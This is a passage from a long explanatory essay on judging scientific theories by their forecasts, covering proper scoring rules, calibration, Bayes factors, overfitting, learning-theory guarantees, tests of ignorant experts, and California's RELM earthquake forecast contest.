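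Falsification ranks B, C and D equally, although D was by far the most useful of the three. Both scoring rules give them different scores. The log score also gives a refuted theory the lowest possible total. A gave zero probability to something that happened, so its total is minus infinity, and no later success can raise it.

A comes second on the Brier score. The penalty for one mistake is at most 1, so nine correct forecasts easily make up for it. Both scores are proper, but one ranks A above a theory that gives the same forecast every day, and the other ranks A below it.

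This disagreement depends on how close to 100 per cent A's "certain" is. At 99 per cent, A's total log score would be −4.70, and A would rank second. At 99.9 per cent it would be −6.92, just ahead of C, and at 99.99 per cent it would be −9.21, putting A last. The Brier score would hardly change. The log score's sensitivity is awkward because people rarely mean their probabilities so exactly.

One remedy is to put a floor under the log score, for example by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. But *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows that this makes the score improper. Someone who thinks rain has a 99.99 per cent chance can then expect a better score by announcing 100 per cent, because the penalty for being wrong is the same either way.

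Ten days are also too few to show which theory is best. MacKay shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the difference between their mean Brier scores over N forecasts has a standard deviation of up to δ/√N from luck alone. A and D always differ by 0.1, so the standard deviation is up to about 0.03, three times the gap between their scores. Even D's lead of 0.12 over B is little more than one standard deviation. MacKay won that first tournament, of 64 World Cup matches, by 0.002 and concluded that he had probably been lucky.

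### Calibration and resolution

A theory is well calibrated if events happen as often as it says they will, so that it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which it gives a 70 per cent chance. Resolution is how well the theory separates days on which rain is more common from days on which it is less common. The mean Brier score combines the two:

mean Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

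To calculate these, we group the days by forecast and find how often it rained in each group.

- Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency of rain. It is the same for every theory.
- Resolution is the average squared difference between f and the frequency in each day's group.
- Calibration error is the average squared difference between each day's forecast and the frequency in its group.

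D forecast a 90 per cent chance of rain for eight days, and it rained on seven of them, a frequency of 0.875. D forecast a 10 per cent chance for two days, and it rained on neither.

| Theory | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 0.1225 | 0.0125 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.21 | 0.1225 | 0.0025 | 0.09 |

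B is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which days will be wet. A and D have the same resolution because they sort the days the same way. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that every proper score, not only Brier's, can be split this way.

Calibration is much easier to repair than resolution. Reading A's "certain" as "90 per cent" turns A into D, but no relabelling of B's forecasts would identify the dry days. Brier gave a real example of poor calibration, a series of 85 rain forecasts in which it rained on only half the occasions when the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80 per cent or more. He advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

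B scores better than C, even though both give the same forecast every day. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that such differences are unavoidable for any proper score that averages a separate score for each forecast. As the forecast p rises, the penalty for a dry day grows and the penalty for a wet day shrinks. For a score to be proper, the ratio of the first rate of change to the second must be p to 1 − p, which changes with p. For every constant forecast to have the same expected score, the ratio would have to stay fixed. So no single score represents "no skill", and anyone who claims that a theory beats guessing should specify what kind of guessing. In this example, B is the hardest constant forecast to beat.

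### From scores to Bayes factors

The probability a theory gives to a whole series of outcomes is the product of the probabilities it gives to them one at a time, each taking the earlier outcomes into account:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a theory's total log score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to all the data. D gave the ten days of weather a probability of 0.0387, and B gave them 0.0022. The ratio is 17.4, and its logarithm, 2.86, is the difference between their total scores. Good pointed out this connection in 1952. As with the sceptic's bets on the coin, betting according to D at B's odds would have multiplied a bettor's money by 17.4, while staking everything on A's forecasts would have bankrupted them.

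Unlike the log score, the total Brier score can change when separate forecasts are combined into one. Suppose a theory gives rain a 90 per cent chance on each of two days, independently, and it rains on both. The two forecasts have squared errors of 0.01 each, or 0.02 in total, but a single forecast of 81 per cent for "rain on both days" has a squared error of 0.036. The total log score is −0.21 in both cases.

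The same connection holds for models that learn as they go. Suppose model E says only that rain has some constant probability, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. After r rainy days out of t, its forecast for the next day is

(r + 1) / (t + 2)

If the first three days are wet, wet and dry, E gives those outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4. After all ten days, the product is 1/1,320, whatever order the seven wet days came in, and the total log score is −7.19. This product is also the likelihood averaged over every possible value of E's adjustable quantity, as in a Bayes factor. E's score is 1.08 lower than B's, so the Bayes factor favours B by about 2.9. The penalty for having an adjustable quantity is therefore the score E lost through poor forecasts while it was still estimating how often it rains.

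In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, Dawid (1984) made this the basis of his prequential approach, a name that combines "predictive" and "sequential". The approach judges a theory or method by a series of forecasts, each using only the data that came before. By this standard, someone who proposed B in advance scores −6.11, but someone who counted the wet days afterwards and then said "70 per cent" gets no score for those ten days.

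Gneiting and Raftery report that Dawid also showed that in long records we can do almost as well without a prior, by basing each forecast on the value that has fitted best so far. This is risky in short records. After two wet days, the best-fitting probability of rain is 100 per cent, and if the third day were dry, that forecast would score minus infinity.

A common alternative is cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly set aside part of the data, fit a model to the rest, and test it on that part. *Prequential Analysis*, a tutorial abstract, points out that in cross-validation two observations can each help forecast the other. This circularity can make a method look better than it is, and it cannot occur when every forecast uses only earlier data.

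### Precise theories and vague ones

Yudkowsky's essay *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* uses the log score to explain why scientists value precise predictions. He imagines an experiment whose result is a whole number from 0 to 99, and four theories about it. A precise theory gives a 90 per cent chance to the number 51, while a vague one gives 9 per cent to each number from 50 to 59. An ignorant theory gives every number 1 per cent. A theory he calls stupid gives 90 per cent to the numbers from 0 to 9. Every theory except the ignorant one spreads its remaining 10 per cent evenly over the other numbers.

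| Theory | Log score if the result is 51 | Total log score if the results are 52, 51 and 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | −0.1 | −13.9 |
| Vague | −2.4 | −7.2 |
| Ignorant | −4.6 | −13.8 |
| Stupid | −6.8 | −20.4 |

No possible result contradicts any of the four theories, so falsification always ranks them equally. A result of 51 falls within the 90 per cent range of both the precise and the vague theory, but the precise theory gave it ten times the probability. Precision is also risky, since after results of 52, 51 and 58 the precise theory is slightly behind the uninformative one.

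Yudkowsky ranks theories by their prior probabilities as well as their scores. In his example, the ignorant theory is initially 20 times as probable as the vague one, and it is still more probable after a single result of 51. After results of 52, 51 and 58, the vague theory is about 36 times as probable as the ignorant one. He needs priors because somebody can always invent a theory that fits past data perfectly, like the rigged law.

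Scoring also requires theorists to state their probabilities beforehand. Otherwise they could claim every result as a success, as Popper accused Freud's followers of doing. Yudkowsky cites the priest Friedrich Spee, who described in 1631 how witchcraft investigators took both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt.

Vague theories can still earn very high scores. If someone makes 100 yes-or-no predictions with 80 per cent confidence and gets 80 right, the likelihood ratio against pure guessing is more than 200 million to 1. Yudkowsky thinks early evolutionary theory was like this. It made few numerical predictions, but it suggested that the Earth was very old. Physicists calculated that the sun could not have been burning for more than about 40 million years. Their calculation was precise, but nobody yet knew about nuclear reactions, and the evolutionists turned out to be right.

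This shows that the more precise theory doesn't always win, but it isn't an example of scoring, because Yudkowsky lists no predictions with probabilities for either side. Biologists in Darwin's time could also have disagreed about how probable the theory made almost any observation. Yudkowsky argues that someone could in principle work out how vague a theory is. In practice, someone must first turn the theory into a set of probabilities, and the score then applies to that person's version of it.

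### Which score should we use?

There are infinitely many proper scores. To make one for yes-or-no events, we can draw any smooth curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 that bends upwards throughout, like a hanging chain. To score a forecast of p, we draw the tangent to the curve at p and take its height at 1 if the event happens, or at 0 if it doesn't. If the real probability is q, the expected score is the height of that tangent at q. The tangent touches the curve at p and lies below it everywhere else, so the expected score is highest when p = q. The curve −p(1 − p) gives the Brier score with its sign reversed.

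Scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalise the same error. Stating 60 per cent when the real probability is 50 raises the expected Brier score by 0.01, and so does stating 1 per cent when it is 11. The expected log score falls about eight times as much in the second case. Forecasters of floods or dam failures have good reason to prefer the log score, because an 11 per cent risk is very different from a 1 per cent risk.

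With more than two outcomes, we also have to decide whether a score should depend on the probabilities given to outcomes that did not happen. MacKay imagines a match that Brazil won, for which one player gave a Brazil win, draw and loss probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and another gave them 55, 45 and 0. The second player gave the actual result a higher probability and has the better log score, but the first has the better Brier score. MacKay finds the Brier ranking rather unfair. The log score is essentially the only proper score for three or more outcomes that depends solely on the probability given to what happened.

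Meteorologists often want a score that also rewards forecasts for being close to what happened. Suppose it rains heavily, and two forecasters had both given heavy rain a 50 per cent chance. One gave the remaining 50 per cent to light rain, and the other gave it to dry weather. The log score and the Brier score rate them equally. The ranked probability score, where lower is better, adds up the squared errors for "dry" and "dry or light rain", which gives 0.25 to the first forecaster and 0.50 to the second. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) extends this idea to categories that have no natural order but are related in other ways.

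Another approach is to ask how people will use the forecasts. For example, someone might carry an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold. Every proper score for yes-or-no events amounts to a weighted average of the losses from the mistakes people would make at different thresholds. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives more weight to those near 0 and 100 per cent.

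In the ten-day example, anyone with a threshold between 10 and 90 per cent would carry an umbrella on the same eight days whether they followed A or D. D's better Brier score comes entirely from its results at more extreme thresholds. Someone with a threshold of 95 per cent minds a needless umbrella 19 times as much as getting wet. With A they would carry one needlessly once, which is as bad as getting wet 19 times. With D they would never carry one and would get wet seven times, so D is better. For someone with a threshold of 5 per cent, getting wet is 19 times as bad as a needless umbrella. They would carry one needlessly once with A and three times with D, so A is better. Most people would therefore find A, a refuted theory, as useful as D, the theory with the best score.

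*Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) notes that little research has examined how to choose a proper score and that most people use one of a few standard ones. It also cites work that builds a score directly from a decision maker's costs and benefits.

### Updating on the score that matters

Every proper score will favour a true theory in the long run if there is one among the candidates, but if all the candidates are false, different scores may permanently favour different theories. For instance, if A and B are the only candidates, the Brier score ranks A higher and the log score ranks B higher.

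Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2020), in *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, therefore change Bayes's theorem itself. Instead of multiplying a model's prior by its likelihood, they multiply it by

exp(w × S)

where S is the model's total on whichever score matters to the user, with higher totals better, and w is a scale factor. If S is the log score and w is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. A bank worried about large losses could instead use a score that concentrates on the worst outcomes.

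They tested the method on daily changes in the US dollar index and the S&P 500 share index, using models they knew were too simple. In virtually all cases, updating on a particular score gave better forecasts by that score than ordinary updating did. They also tested the method on 23,000 annual series from the M4 forecasting competition, using a score that rewards narrow forecast intervals but penalises those that miss the outcome. It almost always beat the usual way of fitting the same model.

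The scale factor w is a weak point. If S is the total Brier score with its sign reversed, A scores −1.0 and B scores −2.1. Starting from equal probabilities, the odds in favour of A become 3 to 1 with w = 1 and 9 to 1 with w = 2. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues propose ways to choose w, but the data do not determine it the way they determine a likelihood ratio.

Statisticians have had a similar argument about Bayes factors. Some vague priors cover an infinite range and cannot add up to 1, so the average likelihood contains an arbitrary constant. *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data* (2017) describes Dawid and Monica Musio's proposal to replace the log score with a proper score in which the constant cancels out. *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio* (2015) objects that comparing models by anything except their likelihoods gives up the coherence of Bayesian reasoning.

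Loaiza-Maya and colleagues keep part of that coherence, since their method gives the same result whether the data arrive all at once or in two batches. They also argue that there is no special reason to prefer ordinary updating when every model is false. This is convincing for a bank that knows which losses it needs to forecast. An astronomer comparing theories of gravity usually has no single decision in mind, and so has a better reason to use the log score, which at least measures how probable each theory made all the data.

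## Does past success show that a theory will predict well?

Scores and Bayes factors measure how well a theory has predicted the data so far. An engineer wants to know how well it will predict future data, a question Popper's account of corroboration left open. Mathematicians, statisticians and economists have proved several theorems about when past success is a guide to future success. The theorems that support relying on past success all assume something about either where the future data will come from or which theories are being compared.

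### Fitting the noise

Measurements contain errors, and a theory with enough adjustable quantities will fit both the errors and the underlying pattern. Statisticians call this overfitting. Suppose that each measurement of the ball on Galileo's slope is off by 0.1, alternately too high and too low. The measured distances after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds are 0.1, 0.9, 4.1, 8.9 and 16.1. One physicist fits the curve d = c × t² to these readings, and another fits a fourth-degree polynomial, which can pass through any five points.

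| Curve | Adjustable quantities | Largest error on the five readings | Prediction for 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = c × t² | 1 | 0.13 | 25.07 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 5 | 0 | 28.1 |

The true distance is 25. The polynomial fits the five readings perfectly, but it would have fitted any other five equally well, so its fit is no evidence about the next one.

Overfitting does not always do this much harm. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" cases, in which models that reproduce noisy data exactly still predict well. So a perfect fit alone does not show that a model will fail.

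### What does a good fit guarantee?

The mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a way to measure the flexibility of a family of theories that sort things into two classes. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) gives the example of a researcher who records people's weight, height and waist size. Each person is a point in three-dimensional space, and the researcher looks for a plane that separates the women from the men.

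The VC dimension of a family is the largest number n for which the family can correctly sort some set of n points under every way of labelling them plus or minus. Straight lines on a sheet of paper have a VC dimension of 3. If three points form a triangle, a line can separate the pluses from the minuses for all eight ways of labelling them. No set of four points has this property. For example, no line separates the pluses from the minuses if the corners of a square alternate between plus and minus. Planes in three-dimensional space have a VC dimension of 4.

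Now suppose that the people in the sample, and the people the researcher will meet later, all come independently from the same population. In one standard version of the guarantee, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that

future error rate ≤ error rate in the sample + √{[h × (ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln 80] / n}

where n is the size of the sample and h is the VC dimension. The table gives the size of the added term, in percentage points.

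| People in the sample | VC dimension 4 | VC dimension 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 9 |

If the best plane misclassifies 3 per cent of a sample of 10,000, the researcher can be fairly confident that it will misclassify no more than about 10 per cent of people in future, even though the researcher used the whole sample to choose it. For a family of VC dimension 100, the same sample error would give a limit of 28 per cent, and if the VC dimension is infinite there is no guarantee.

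This answers the engineer only if the future data come from the same source as the past data. The rigged law agrees with Galileo's law at every time measured so far, so if future measurements were drawn at random from the same five times, both laws would go on succeeding. But the laws first disagree on a measurement after 5 seconds, where that assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

### Two kinds of dimension

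Popper's dimension looks similar, since it is the largest number of observations that cannot refute a theory. But Popper's definition requires that *no* set of that size can refute the theory, while the VC dimension requires only that *some* set cannot. Corfield and colleagues illustrate the difference with three people:

| | Weight (kg) | Height (cm) | Waist (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 60 | 160 | 80 |
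| Man | 70 | 170 | 90 |
| Woman | 80 | 180 | 100 |

These points lie on a straight line with the man in the middle, so no plane separates him from the women. Three people are therefore enough to refute the claim that some plane sorts everyone correctly, which gives the claim a Popper dimension of only 2. Corfield and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to elliptical orbits. Popper gave these a dimension of 5, but no ellipse passes through three points on a straight line, so by his definition the dimension is 2.

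They suggest that Popper was interested in a different activity. His scientist looks for the three awkward people, while the guarantee applies to a researcher who takes whatever data arrive. This reading is generous, but it explains why both numbers can be useful.

Popper's other way of finding a theory's dimension, counting its adjustable quantities, is harder to defend. For example, one family labels each number x plus or minus according to the sign of sin(bx), where only b is adjustable. This family can give the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on any labels we like. To find the right b, we start with 1, add 10 if the first point should be minus, 100 if the second should be, 1,000 if the third should be, and so on, and then multiply the total by π. For plus, minus, plus, this gives b = 101π, and the sines of 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π are positive, negative and positive. The recipe works for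 any number of points, so the VC dimension is infinite.

Corfield and colleagues write that this family of sine curves can fit any finite set of points. That is slightly too strong, because 1 and −1 always get opposite labels, but their main point holds. Popper called sine curves simple, yet this family has unlimited flexibility with only one adjustable quantity.

### Are falsifiable theories better at predicting?

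*Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable* (Balduzzi, 2014) connects falsifiability with prediction more directly. It treats a theory as a set of predictors. For example, a crude theory of the weather might contain just two, "rain every day" and "dry every day". There are eight possible records of three days' weather. The theory fits two of them perfectly, and in each of the other six its better predictor is wrong on one day out of three, so its average error over the eight records is 1/4. Balduzzi doubles this average to get the theory's falsifiability, which is 1/2 here. A theory that can fit every record scores 0, and a theory with only one predictor scores 1. Over 1,000 days, the crude theory scores about 0.975.

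The theorem compares a forecaster who uses the theory day by day with someone who picks the theory's best predictor after seeing all the data:

forecaster's error rate − best predictor's error rate ≤ 1 − falsifiability

With the crude theory, a good forecaster can therefore expect to be wrong on at most 2.5 per cent more of the 1,000 days than the better of the two predictors. Balduzzi calls a theory falsifiable if its score approaches 1 as the record gets longer, and learnable if the forecaster's disadvantage shrinks to zero. The theorem implies that every falsifiable theory is learnable.

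The guarantee is only relative to the two predictors, and a highly falsifiable theory can still be useless for prediction. If half the days are wet, both predictors are wrong half the time, so a forecaster who does nearly as well as they do is no better than a coin toss.

How much past success shows depends on what we assume about the data. If they come independently from one fixed source, a theory's falsifiability and its success so far together limit its future errors, and Balduzzi accepts that this is a measurable kind of confirmation. A second version of the theorem assumes nothing about the source, which may even be an opponent who knows the forecaster's method and tries to defeat it. The forecaster can still do almost as well as the best predictor by choosing partly at random, but nobody can say how good the best predictor will be. In Balduzzi's example, a billion zeros are followed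 by a billion coin tosses, so a perfect record on the zeros would be no evidence of success on the tosses.

Balduzzi concludes that learning theory supports Popper's ideas about falsifiability, including his rejection of confirmation. The theorem supports Popper's view that success guarantees nothing without an assumption about the future. The support for falsifiability is looser, because Popper counts a theory as falsifiable if it forbids a single possible observation report, whereas Balduzzi's condition requires it to fit nearly all long records badly. This condition is closer to Popper's degrees of testability, and Balduzzi admits that the two notions do not match exactly.

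### Passing a test without knowing anything

Economists have also studied forecasters who know nothing and only want to look competent. One test is calibration, which compares forecast probabilities with actual frequencies. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto 2021) describes a method, published by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1998, that lets an ignorant forecaster pass a calibration test whatever the weather. The method has to use chance, because any fixed rule would fail if the weather were dry whenever the rule gave rain at least a 50 per cent chance and wet whenever it gave less. If the forecaster chooses partly at random between figures, the weather cannot depend in this way on the one she announces.

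Tests other than calibration have the same problem. Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni considered every test that gives a result in a finite time and that someone who knows the true probabilities is likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are. They proved that someone who knows nothing about those probabilities can also pass any such test with high probability, by choosing her forecasts at random in the right way.

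Pomatto gives an example in which a forecaster passes if she gives the data a higher probability than a benchmark does. Suppose the benchmark is a fair coin and the data are ten tosses. The benchmark gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, calls it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. She fails only if the sequence she picked turns up, so she passes 99.9 per cent of the time.

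One could require her to beat the benchmark by a factor of 20. If the coin is fair, nobody has more than a 1 in 20 chance of doing that, for the same reason that nobody can reliably multiply their money in a fair game. But an expert who knows that the coin is fair, and says so, would always fail this test.

### Does it help to demand a falsifiable theory?

In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) asked whether Popper's requirement would screen out ignorant experts. In their model, a tester, Alice, pays an expert, Bob, for a theory that he must hand over before any data arrive. The theory must be falsifiable in a strong sense: whatever has happened so far, it must rule out some possible continuation. If something it ruled out ever happens, Bob pays a penalty. Bob may know nothing, and he judges every plan by the worst data that could occur.

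Suppose first that one ball is drawn from an urn that may contain balls of 100 colours. A contract pays Bob 1 to declare one colour impossible and fines him 50 if that colour is drawn. If he chooses red, the worst case is a red ball, which leaves him with −49. If he picks a colour at random, the chance that he named the drawn colour is 1 in 100, whatever that colour is. His expected payoff is therefore 1 − 50/100 = 0.5, so he accepts the contract. Making him exclude ten colours would raise his risk of the fine to 10 in 100, but an honest expert who had seen that the urn held equal numbers of every colour would face the same risk.

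Alice might hope to catch Bob by watching for ever. Suppose there are two possible outcomes each day. Bob divides the future into blocks of 10 days, 11 days, 12 days and so on. For each block he picks a sequence of outcomes at random and declares that it will not occur in that block. Whatever happens, the chance that he is ever wrong is less than

1/2¹⁰ + 1/2¹¹ + 1/2¹² + … = 1/512

His theory is always falsifiable, but it will almost certainly never be false. If Alice raises the penalty, Bob can start with longer blocks.

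Olszewski and Sandroni also considered contracts under which Alice pays Bob later if the data agree with his theory. They proved, under some mathematical conditions, that an ignorant Bob will accept any such contract that an informed expert would accept. The proof treats Bob and nature as opponents in a game. If nature had to choose its probabilities first and Bob knew them, he could announce them and do as well as any expert. According to the minimax theorem, a player in such a game who can choose at random does essentially as well without knowing the opponent's choice. So Bob can pick his theory at random in a way that lets him expect to do almost as well as an expert who knows the probabilities.

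They did find one contract that works. Bob receives 0.1 at the start. Alice then uses his theory to find a number m for which the theory gives at most a 1 per cent chance that the first black swan will appear after m or more white ones. Bob pays 1 if it appears that late. If his theory says that each swan has a 90 per cent chance of being white, m is 44. An honest expert expects to gain at least 0.09. An ignorant Bob can pick his theory at random, but some number, perhaps 10,000, will be larger than m for at least 90 per cent of the theories he might pick. If the first black swan follows 10,000 white ones, he expects to lose at least 0.8.

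Olszewski and Sandroni take this as an argument that refutation is a better guide for research than verification, though not in Popper's form. Bob's pessimism strengthens their negative results, because if even he accepts a contract, more hopeful frauds will too. But it weakens their positive result, because only the thought of one freakish run of swans deters him, and a slightly less pessimistic Bob would take the 0.1. They acknowledge as a weakness that the contract would catch him only on such runs, and cite a more complicated one that would catch him on many more.

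### Knowing something in advance

Alice can do better if she knows what kind of process she is dealing with. Pomatto proved that whenever a restricted set of theories allows a test that ignorant forecasters cannot be sure of passing, a likelihood test can serve as one. To pass, the expert has to give the data a higher probability than a hypothetical Bayesian who starts with an uninformative prior over the allowed theories.

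For example, suppose everyone agrees that a coin has some constant probability of heads, and the expert must say what it is. The Bayesian starts by treating every value as equally probable. If the true value is 0.54 and the expert knows it, she will beat the Bayesian over 1,000 tosses about 99 per cent of the time. Someone who names a value at random has about an 8 per cent chance of doing so. For any other method of guessing, there is some true value at which the guesser's chance is no better than about 8 per cent.

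*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) proposes another test for a restricted class of theories. The expert must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An ignorant expert cannot manipulate this test, but it too would be impossible without the restriction.

### Testing two experts against each other

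A tester can do without these restrictions when comparing two experts, one of whom knows the true probabilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, showed that a simple test can identify the informed expert, even if the tester knows nothing about those probabilities.

Imagine a place where the chance of rain is 90 per cent on half the days and 10 per cent on the others, in no particular order. One forecaster knows which days are which, and the other says 50 per cent every day. Both are well calibrated. But suppose that over ten days the more probable outcome occurs nine times. The informed forecaster has then given the data a probability higher by a factor of

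(0.9/0.5)⁹ × (0.1/0.5) ≈ 40

However the ignorant forecaster makes her forecasts, even at random, she has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever giving the data 20 times the probability that the informed forecaster gave them. This is because her likelihood divided by his is an e-value against the true theory, and e-values against a true theory are rarely large.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain why this reverses the earlier result. With only one expert, a lottery over different chances of rain is equivalent to a single probability. "50 per cent every day" is then a correct description of the weather, and a test that accepts every true theory has to accept it. If a second expert knows each day's actual chance, the lottery and the single probability are no longer equivalent.

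Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, use calibration instead of likelihood. They check whether each expert is calibrated given what the others forecast. In the example, it rains on about 90 per cent of the days when the informed forecaster says 90 per cent. The other forecaster says 50 per cent on those days, so she fails. An expert who knows the true probabilities will pass this test whatever the others do.

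*On comparison of expert* (2017) starts from a short list of properties that any comparison of two forecasters should have. Essentially only one test has them all, and it is closely related to the likelihood ratio. This is a further reason to rank theories by likelihood or log score.

Comparative tests have two limits. If the experts' forecasts become nearly identical, no test can separate them quickly, though it then matters less whom we believe. More seriously, the guarantee holds only if one expert knows the true probabilities. If neither does, as is usually the case when scientists compare two theories, we can still use the likelihoods to tell who has done better so far, but the theorem no longer implies that the winner knows anything. A long lead over a good rival is better evidence of knowledge than passing a test alone, but it does not prove it.

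### Does it matter whether the theory came first?

In these tests, the experts make their predictions before the data arrive, but scientists often construct a theory when they already have some of the data. A theory accommodates data if somebody designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. By this definition, a theory can predict a fact that everyone already knew.

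Philosophers have disputed since the nineteenth century whether a theory gains more support from data it predicted or from data it was built to fit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). William Whewell thought that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result must be true, while John Stuart Mill thought that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". Some later philosophers have held that data a theory was built to fit give it no support at all. Mayo offers a simple counterexample, in which a teacher calculates the average of a class's test scores. The teacher built the hypothesis about the average from the scores, and the scores establish it beyond reasonable doubt.

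Patrick Maher's thought experiment supports the opposite view. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the random-looking results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 outcomes before any tosses and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person far more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so a reliable method is a much more likely explanation than luck, even if we had thought such methods almost impossible. Marc Lange replied that if the 99 tosses alternate perfectly between tails and heads, we trust both people about equally. This suggests that prediction matters only as a sign of something else.

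Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that successful prediction is often a sign that the theorist has not overfitted the data. They imagine two scientists. Annie Accommodator uses all the data to build her theory, while Penny Predictor uses only some and accurately predicts the rest.

In the example of the ball, suppose Penny saw only the first three readings, 0.1, 0.9 and 4.1. The next two were 8.9 and 16.1. If she had fitted d = c × t², she would have predicted 9.16 and 16.28. If she had overfitted by drawing a parabola exactly through the three points, she would have predicted 9.7 and 17.7. So if we know only that her predictions were accurate, we have some reason to think she did not overfit. Annie's good fit to all five readings gives us no such reason, because she could have achieved it with the fourth-degree polynomial.

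If we can inspect both theories, we can check for overfitting directly. Hitchcock and Sober use a score that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised to estimate how well a family of curves will predict:

ln P(data | best-fitting curve in the family) − number of adjustable quantities

If the typical error of a reading is 0.1, then d = c × t² scores −3.4 and the fourth-degree polynomial scores −5.0, leaving out a constant that is the same for both. The simpler curve has the better score, and it no longer matters who saw which readings first. Hitchcock and Sober therefore think accommodation is a fault only when the scientist's method does not guard against overfitting.

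This is convincing for ordinary curve-fitting, but Akaike's score doesn't penalize the rigged law, which has no more adjustable quantities than Galileo's, any more heavily. Maher's idea is more helpful. The recipe for the rigged law could have produced any prediction for 5 seconds, so someone who knows where the law came from has good reason not to trust it. But that judgement is about the recipe and can't be drawn from the five measurements alone.

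Accommodation may also have an advantage. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that a scientist who has already announced a theory may be tempted to manipulate or invent data to fit it. Such fraud is less likely if the scientist designed the theory to fit existing data. Dellsén mentions climate models, which researchers often adjust to match past records. Critics may reasonably ask whether the researchers have overfitted the models to those records, but they cannot easily claim that somebody faked the records to suit the models.

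## What happened when scientists tested or scored rival forecasts?

Seismologists, epidemiologists and consciousness researchers have run contests in which rivals submitted their predictions before the data came in, so that nobody could fit a theory to the results. The seismologists used both pass-or-fail tests and scores. The epidemiologists relied mainly on scores, and the consciousness researchers on pass-or-fail criteria.

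### Earthquakes in California

Nobody has found a reliable way to predict individual earthquakes, so seismologists forecast how many to expect in each place. In 2000 a group of them formed the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) project to compare such forecasts for California. According to *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment*, by Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues, the group divided California and its surroundings into about 7,700 cells, each 0.1 degrees across. Each team filed a table of how many earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more it expected in each cell from 2006 through 2010, broken down by magnitude. No team could change its table after filing it. When one team found mistakes in its forecast in November 2006, the organisers entered the corrected version separately and tested it only on later earthquakes.

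The teams had different ideas about where earthquakes happen. Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson assumed that larger earthquakes strike where there have been many small ones, so they smoothed a map of past earthquakes of magnitude 2 and above. Another team expected large earthquakes wherever seismic activity had fluctuated strongly. Others based their forecasts on how fast the ground is deforming or the faults are slipping.

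The organisers first tested each forecast on its own. The number test asks whether the total number of earthquakes is plausible on the forecast. If a forecast expects λ earthquakes, the test takes the probability of exactly n to be

P(n) = λⁿ × e^(−λ) / n!

which statisticians call a Poisson distribution. Leaving out aftershocks, Helmstetter's team expected about 21 earthquakes in five years. There were 17 in 2006–2010, and the chance of 17 or fewer is about 22 per cent, so the forecast passed. When later researchers applied the same table to 2011–2015, there were only 12 earthquakes. The chance of 12 or fewer is about 2.3 per cent, just under the limit of 2.5, so this time it failed.

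A second test checks the forecast's locations. A computer simulates thousands of sets of earthquakes from the forecast and calculates the log-likelihood of each set. The forecast fails if the real earthquakes have a lower log-likelihood than nearly all the simulated sets. A third test does the same for magnitudes.

To compare two forecasts, A and B, the seismologists calculate the information gain per earthquake:

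[ln P(data | A) − ln P(data | B)] / number of earthquakes

The gain per earthquake is the difference between the two log scores divided by the number of earthquakes. A gain of 0.7 means that, for each earthquake, A made the data about twice as probable as B did. A further test checks whether the gain is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

RELM's original comparative test was less successful, because it could rate forecast A worse than forecast B and also B worse than A. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) explains that it was another test of whether a single forecast fitted the data. The contradictory results were possible because two forecasts can both fit badly.

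Halfway through the experiment, most of the forecasts were consistent with the earthquakes so far. Pass-or-fail tests could not identify the best one, but comparing the forecasts with each other could. By the end there had been 31 earthquakes, and *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2013) found that the forecast by Helmstetter's team was the best of the 17, with or without aftershocks.

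### A forecast that failed and still won

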